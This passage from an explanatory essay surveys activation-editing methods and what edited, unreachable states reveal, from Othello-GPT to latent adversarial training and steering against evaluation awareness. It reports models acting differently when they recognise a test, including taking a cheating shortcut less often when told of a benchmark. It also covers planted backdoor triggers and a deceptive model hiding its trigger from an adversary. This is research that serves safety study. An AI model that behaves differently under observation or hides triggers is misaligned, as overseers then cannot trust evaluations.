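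The library would label a flagged edit pernicious even if it worked through the model's normal mechanism, because such an edit should also have a large effect. It might not flag an edit that uses a planted pathway but stays close to natural states. In Grant and colleagues' network with a third answer, an edit that seems harmless in one context changes the answer in another. Nadaf describes the tool as only a partial mitigation, but it may still help experimenters find the patches that are far from natural states and need a closer look.

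### Keeping edits closer to natural states

The simplest remedy is to take replacement values from real runs instead of using zeros or arbitrary numbers. Causal scrubbing does this systematically by resampling activations from other inputs. Liu and Chen describe it as keeping activations within their natural distribution, while Grant and colleagues list it among the methods that deliberately create unnatural states. Both descriptions can be right, because individually natural values may form an unnatural combination.

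Grant and colleagues' own remedy is to add a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, when training DAS. For each edit they find natural states that already have the values the edit is meant to produce, and average them. If h_CL is this average and ĥ the edited state, the penalty is

½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The penalty is smallest when the edited state is close to the average and points in the same direction. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, a small amount of this penalty moved the edited states closer to natural ones without making the edits less accurate.

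On a small artificial task, Grant and colleagues also tried a version of the penalty that applies only to the directions DAS identifies as important. The earth mover's distance from natural states along those directions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy rose slightly. Directions trained with this penalty on one group of classes also worked better on other classes. Over 30 training runs, the distance from natural states accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on those other classes. This is evidence that staying close to natural states is useful, but the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful departures, and they say it can't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways.

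The average can also be a poor target for an edit. In Grant and colleagues' example with three units, the two natural states for class A average to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units output 0 for this state, so an edit that matched the average perfectly would make the network answer B instead of A.

Liu and Chen instead added a penalty to the DAS training loss for unnatural activity in later layers, measured as the distance between the later MLP activations and those on ordinary prompts with the intended answer. On the he/she task, the share of successes that relied mainly on out-of-range planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But with the main directions excluded, at least 92% of the remaining successes came through planted units. The penalty helps DAS find the genuine mechanism when that mechanism is available, but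 otherwise it mostly lowers the number of false successes. Liu and Chen tested it only on GPT-2.

Another approach is to correct the state after the edit. Liu and Chen describe work by Luo and colleagues, who trained a diffusion model (a generative model that learns to turn noise into realistic samples) on a language model's activations and used it to move steered activations back towards realistic ones. A diffusion model can represent a much more complicated set of natural states than a Gaussian can. But the method still checks only the edited activations, and in Liu and Chen's experiments the edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were often the ones closest to natural states.

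### When the cues always occurred together

All of these remedies need a set of natural states to aim for, which is a problem when an experimenter wants to separate two cues that always agreed in training. A state in which the cues disagree is meant to differ from every training state, so a method that pulls edits towards the training states will pull the two cues back together.

In the agent with three numbers, this correction can reverse a correct result. The training states are (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), so a method fitted to them would treat the line through these two points as natural. Suppose the experimenter has found the right edit for a wall without a coin, (0, 1, 0). A real frame of this kind produces the same state, and the agent correctly goes right. The correction replaces this state with the nearest point on the line, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which is a mixture of the two training states. The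 score there is ⅓ − 0.5, or about −0.17, so the agent wrongly goes left.

A penalty has the same effect gradually as its weight λ increases. If the experimenter minimizes the squared distance from (0, 1, 0) plus λ times the squared distance from the line, the resulting point lies a fraction λ/(1 + λ) of the way from (0, 1, 0) to the line. The agent's choice changes once λ is greater than 3.

The counterfactual latent loss requires natural states that already have the intended values, in this case a wall and no coin, and none occur in training. Grant and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with the Llama model. Their dataset contained few suitable states, so they generated new inputs to produce them. An experimenter could do the same in CoinRun by moving the coin, but would then have the input that the edit was supposed to replace. The version of the loss that treats each direction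 separately is more flexible, since it could take the "no coin" value from frames with neither cue and the "wall" value from frames with both. However, it would not constrain h3, and the patched agent went the wrong way because h3 was left at 1.

Tests for hidden pathways can make a similar mistake. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(wall − coin). It is off in every training frame because the two cues always agree, but an edit that removes only the coin signal turns it on. A test that holds the neuron within its training range would switch it off, and might classify the edit as a wrong-mechanism success. But a real frame with a wall and no coin would also turn the neuron on. Whether a pathway counts as hidden depends on the set of inputs, as reachability does, and the training inputs are the wrong set for a decoupling experiment.

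An experimenter could try to let the two cues vary freely and require only the rest of the state to be natural. They would need to know which numbers belong to the cues, and training data in which the cues always agree isn't enough to determine this. In the three-number agent, h3 equals the wall signal in every training state. Someone who left the coin signal free but kept h3 equal to the wall signal would set h3 to 1 and get (0, 1, 1), which no input produces.

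## What the response to an unreachable state can still show

When no input reproduces an edited state, the network's response is hard to judge because there is usually no independent standard for what it should be. The board game Othello provides one. Its rules determine the legal moves on any arrangement of discs, including those no game can produce, so an experimenter can check a network's response to an impossible board against the rules.

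### Editing the board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. If a row has an empty square, then a white disc, then a black one, Black can play on the empty square. If the white disc were black, this row would no longer make that move legal.

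Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, a network of the kind used for language, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network predicts the next move from only the list of moves so far, with one token for each of the 60 squares that players can fill. The researchers did not give it the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy.

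To test whether the network keeps track of the board, Li and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the state of each square (empty, black or white) from the activations. At the seventh of the eight layers, the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, against about 26% on an untrained network. The researchers also used the probes to edit the activations. They chose a square, such as one with a white disc that they wanted to turn black, and used gradient descent to change the activations at the latest move until the probe's reading changed.

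A single edit did not last. In the paper's illustrated example, the next layer changed the disc back. Later layers still read the activations at earlier moves, which came from the original game. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth to the last, and the disc stayed black.

They tested the method on 1,000 cases in which some legal game could produce the edited board and 1,000 in which none could. A board with an empty square in the centre is impossible, for example, because discs never leave the board. If the edited board allowed N legal moves, they took the network's N most likely moves and counted the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed.

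| Edited board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some legal game produces it | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| No legal game produces it | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Each wrong prediction counts twice here, because an illegal move in the list always takes the place of a legal one. So the edited network predicted about one wrong move for every 17 possible boards and one for every 33 impossible boards.

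The later layers can therefore work out the legal moves on boards that no training game contained. A network that had only memorized which moves go with which boards would not be expected to get these right. A hidden pathway through a dormant unit is also an unlikely explanation. Gradient descent optimized only the probe's reading of one square and did not use the list of legal moves, whereas a DAS search optimizes the network's output directly. The dormant unit would have had to produce the right list of moves by accident for hundreds of different boards.

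In a further experiment, the researchers edited the squares one at a time and measured how much each edit changed the probability of the network's preferred move. In the network trained on random games, editing the squares that made the move legal changed this probability the most.

Each impossible board, though, differed by only one disc from a board reached in a real game, so the experiment gives little evidence about boards with twenty discs out of place.

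The two sets differ only in whether a legal game can produce the edited board. In both sets, almost certainly no legal game produces the edited activations. The edits leave the activations at earlier moves unchanged, and by the injectivity argument these determine every move but the last. A matching game could therefore differ only in its last move, but changing that move changes at least two squares of the board, and the edit changes one. The network still responded correctly once the researchers had overridden the leftover signals at enough layers.

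### Situations that nobody can write down

Safety researchers have a practical reason to test networks on states they can't produce with an input. In adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs on which a model behaves badly, and developers train the model to behave better on them. The safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that some of these inputs may be impossible to construct during training. In his example, a model misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Such an input exists because the number isn't prime, but the adversary can't write it down. The model may still receive it one day if somebody publishes the factors.

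Christiano proposed that the adversary should only have to describe the situation. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) develops the proposal and calls such a description a pseudo-input. Christiano required that it be easy enough for the model to avoid unacceptable behaviour on every pseudo-input, and easy for the adversary to find a pseudo-input on which the model behaves unacceptably, if one exists. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is a fair description, but "Inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" is unfair because it includes the bad behaviour, so no model could pass.

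Hubinger replaces this rule with a calculation. He scores a description by multiplying the probability that a situation fitting it occurs in real use by the probability that the model would behave unacceptably in that situation. If one input in 1,000 fits the description and the model would misbehave on half of those, the score is 0.0005. Unfair descriptions therefore matter little if the situations they describe are improbable.

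The difficult part is estimating how the model would behave in a situation that nobody can show it. Hubinger would give this task to a strengthened version of the model itself, helped by people and by tools that inspect the network. Editing activations is more direct, because one can put the model in the state the situation would cause and see what it does.

### Moving the search into the activations

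In *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022), Adam Jermyn proposed training a model, the Agent, to behave well while another program, the Surgeon, alters its activations to make it behave as badly as possible. If the Agent would misbehave only when shown the factors of RSA-2048, the Surgeon could trigger that behavior without knowing the factors, by finding the change in activations they would cause.

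Let R be the set of states that real inputs can produce, and T a larger set that contains R. If the model behaves acceptably on every state in T, it also behaves acceptably on every real input, including those that nobody can write down. But if the model behaves badly on a state in T that is outside R, there may be no input that causes this behaviour. Steering a Llama model into complying with harmful requests, as Mishra and colleagues did, therefore doesn't show that a user could get the same result with a prompt.

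Jermyn recognizes that T can be too large. If the aim is for a language model never to output the word "kill", a Surgeon allowed to edit the final layer can always push the activations towards that word, however safe the model is. He therefore suggests keeping the Surgeon away from the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and limiting the size of each change.

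These limits make the Surgeon's successes more informative, but T may then no longer contain all of R. A commenter on Jermyn's post gives an example. Suppose one activation is near 0 on ordinary inputs but rises to 50 when the factors of RSA-2048 appear, and the model misbehaves when it exceeds 20. A Surgeon that can add at most 5 will never trigger the misbehaviour, so the model passes even though a real input would trigger it. The commenter suggests a total budget instead, which the Surgeon could use for one large change or many small ones. Even a good choice of T gives a guarantee only if the Surgeon checks all of it, and a gradient search can miss some states, as it does in inversion.

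Other commenters worry that the training could teach the Agent to hide its switch from the Surgeon without removing it. Jermyn agrees that this can happen. He also thinks the method can't repair a model that is already robustly deceptive, so developers would have to use it from early in training.

### What latent adversarial training achieved

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested the idea on three tasks. For each input x with correct answer y, their adversary looks for the vector δ, no longer than ε, that makes the loss

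L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

as large as possible. Training then changes the model's weights to make this worst-case loss small. Ordinary adversarial training does the same with δ added to x. The researchers note that real inputs can't produce every internal state. They regard this as an advantage, because it lets the adversary find failures for which nobody has an example.

They poisoned each model's training data to plant eight triggers, such as a particular image patch that led to a wrong label. They then trained the models further on clean data without the triggers, using ordinary adversarial training, latent adversarial training, or, as a control, random changes to the activations.

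The largest gains were in image classification, with a ResNet-50 network. The researchers plotted the best trade-offs between accuracy on normal images and robustness, and measured the area under the resulting curve. Latent training improved this area 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both on 18 kinds of attack not included in training and on planted patch triggers. For triggers that were natural features of an image, the advantage was 1.5%. In a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries in text, the advantages were only about 1%.

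The results were mixed for Llama-2-7B, a chat model. Latent training removed planted triggers better than ordinary adversarial training with one set of conversations and worse with another, although the triggers were the same. Some settings made a trigger more entrenched, which also happened with ordinary adversarial training and with random changes. In both text tasks, the ordinary adversary altered embedding vectors rather than words, so it also trained the models on states that no text produces.

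Casper and colleagues found latent training less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and harder to set up. The results depended on which layer they edited, and they had no principled way to choose ε. They kept every altered activation between the lowest and highest values in the current batch to stop the adversary from pushing the model into irrelevant states. This limits each value separately but still allows unnatural combinations, so some of the training may have gone into defending against states that no input can produce. For safety, that training is wasted rather than harmful, though it may use up some of the model's capacity.

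### Suppressing a model's recognition of a test

Safety testers also edit activations to suppress a language model's evaluation awareness, instead of using a realistic environment. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), a linear classifier can separate test prompts from real ones using the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, and it classifies current safety tests as tests. If the model represents the difference as a direction, testers can try to subtract that direction from the activations.

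Developers now do this before they release models. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic's document on the model's capabilities and safety, describes three vectors, each computed from pairs of similar prompts that differ in one concept. The concepts are whether an agent recognizes that it is being tested, whether someone is monitoring its outputs, and whether it behaves differently when observed. Anthropic subtracted each vector at all layers, scaled to about a tenth of the typical length of the activations. Stronger edits began to produce garbled or odd output.

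The control vectors came from sentence pairs unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. If steering made the model behave worse regardless of the vector's direction, these vectors would too.

Subtracting the three vectors made the model mention tests less often and moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits, while the control vectors had smaller or insignificant effects. The clearest increase was in cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The edited model still misbehaved less than the unedited Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic ran these experiments on an early version of the model, so the results don't exactly describe the released version.

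The control makes it unlikely that general damage caused the increase, but it doesn't show which part of the vectors did. Prompts about an agent that realizes it is being tested may also contain suspicion of the other party. Removing suspicion would make a model more helpful to someone with bad intentions, even if it didn't change whether the model takes the situation to be real. A vector for wariness towards users, computed from prompts that don't mention tests, would be a stricter control.

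The edits also leave much of the recognition in place. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic steered the model during a contrived test that gave it an opportunity to blackmail someone. Steering nearly eliminated the model's remarks about being tested. The researchers then used an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words, to interpret the activations at 50 tokens sampled from each transcript. Steering substantially reduced the share of transcripts with signs of unspoken recognition, but it remained fairly high. The buzzsaw edit in CoinRun was similarly incomplete.

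Part of the remainder could be measurement error, because one suspicious description among the 50 was enough to flag a transcript. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test at 2% of tokens, it would flag about 64% of transcripts even if the model never recognized a test. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than the percentage of transcripts flagged.

These experiments give good evidence that the representations influence behaviour during tests, which is a claim about how the network works, but much weaker evidence about behaviour in real use. The steered model is still responding to a contrived scenario, with one of its signals turned down, and a real conversation would produce a different state. The one-way argument doesn't help, because the set of steered states doesn't contain the real ones, so real inputs may still lead to bad behaviour even if the steered model behaves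 well.

*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) describes training models to suppress information about whether they are in a test or in real use. Across several families of models, the effect was uneven and did not grow steadily as suppression got stronger.

### Checking these edits against inputs

It isn't clear whether recognizing a test should make a model behave better or worse. It may behave better because it expects a grade. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), it may also comply more readily with harmful requests because nothing real seems to be at stake. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models at OpenAI in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests.

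Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its results. Telling it what the test was for improved them substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. So an edit that removes only the idea of being tested might target the wrong thing, at least for these models. Their results may depend instead on what the model infers the testers want.

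Other models do respond to merely being told that they are in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then took the shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This is a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it edits no activations, so any user could reproduce the model's states with the same prompt.

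Inputs can easily make a model more certain that it is being tested, but a sentence insisting that the situation is real may only arouse suspicion. Edits are therefore most attractive for making the model less certain, where no input is available for comparison. Testers could first check whether adding the vector to a task has the same effect as the line about a benchmark. If it does, they would have some reason to trust the effect of subtracting it. But the maze experiments showed that a vector can work in one direction and fail in the other.

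Changing the input is sometimes enough to stop a model from recognizing that it is being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) found that deleting instructions that prompt a model to reflect on its own situation eliminated this awareness, even in capable models. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how researchers at the UK AI Security Institute summarized tasks from deployment data and ran them in a test environment, which lets them separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings. Where such inputs work, they are better than an edit, because a real input produces the model's state.

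### Meaning by cause and meaning by use

A disagreement about what an internal state means underlies these cases. On one view, a state means whatever normally causes it, so a coin detector stands for coins because coins normally activate it. An unreachable state has no normal cause, so on this view it has no settled meaning. On another view, a state means whatever the later layers do with it. Every state then has a meaning, because the later layers produce an output for any activation values.

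If a state's meaning depends on how the network uses it, an edited Othello state represents the impossible board, because the network lists the moves that would be legal on that board. This account is slightly coarse, since two boards that allow the same moves would have the same meaning if judged only by the output.

An account that defines a state's meaning by its cause can reach the same answer by treating the state as a combination of parts. No game causes the whole state, but a black disc on a certain square normally causes the pattern that the probe reads as a black disc there. Combining the readings for all the squares gives a complete board. This works only if the parts keep their meanings in new combinations, which their usual causes can't guarantee. In Othello, the evidence that they do is the network's list of legal moves, so the causal account has to rely on how the network uses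 the state.

In the agent with three numbers, the parts of the patched state (0, 1, 1) contradict each other if we interpret them by what causes them, because they stand for no coin, a wall, and both cues together. The agent responds to this state as it does to an empty frame, so the two are equivalent in use. That gives the state a definite meaning, but it doesn't answer the experimenter's question about a wall without a coin.

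So meaning by use is enough for questions about the later layers, such as whether they apply the rules of Othello to any board. A question about a situation in the world also depends on f, which determines the state that the situation would cause. In Othello, the rules can substitute for f because they specify the right response even to an impossible board. No such rules specify how a model that has stopped recognizing tests would behave in real use, which is what the testers are trying to find out.

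### Unnatural stimulation in brains

Neuroscientists face the same question when they stimulate a brain directly. Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) had monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots was moving while a weak current excited neurons that respond to one direction. The monkeys chose that direction more often. The current makes neighbouring neurons fire together in a way that moving dots would not, yet the rest of the brain apparently treated this activity as a sign of motion.

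In *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code* (2017), the neuroscientists Mehrdad Jazayeri and Arash Afraz set out a geometric framework for interpreting such experiments, which distinguishes stimulation that stays within the brain's natural patterns of activity from stimulation that does not. If a pattern never occurs naturally, its effect shows that the neurons can influence behaviour, but it is weak evidence of what they contribute to ordinary perception. The monkey experiment is easier to interpret than most, because the direction the neurons normally respond to predicted which way the choices would shift.

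### Models that report an injected concept

Researchers can ask a language model about an edit to its activations, which they cannot do with Othello-GPT or monkeys. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations, then added a vector for some concept in some trials and nothing in others. The models sometimes noticed the injection and named the concept. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported a vector for text in capital letters before the vector had affected any words the model could have read back, so it must have used its internal state.

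This supports meaning by use, because the later layers could name a state that no prompt had caused. But the vector came from ordinary prompts about the concept, so the result fits both views. Lindsey also warns that other details in the answers may be invented. For instance, the wording of the question may have prompted the model to call the injected thought too intense.

Later work casts doubt on how much of an injected concept a model recognizes. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) concludes that detection doesn't depend on what the concept is, so a model might register that something is unusual and guess at the content. The grading rules in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) allow for the opposite case, in which a model denies any injection but says it is having its usual thoughts about the injected word. The state would then have its ordinary meaning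 for the later layers, with no sign that it was unusual.

Which of these happens matters for any edit meant to simulate a situation. If the later layers can detect the edit, the model is responding to it as well as to the simulated situation. In an experiment meant to remove a model's recognition of a test, the edit could itself become evidence of a test. The risk may be smaller in safety audits, because models in the injection experiments had been told that an injection was possible and audited models normally haven't. Testers could measure the risk by asking the steered model, in a separate run, whether it notices anything unusual, and comparing its answers with those under the control vectors.
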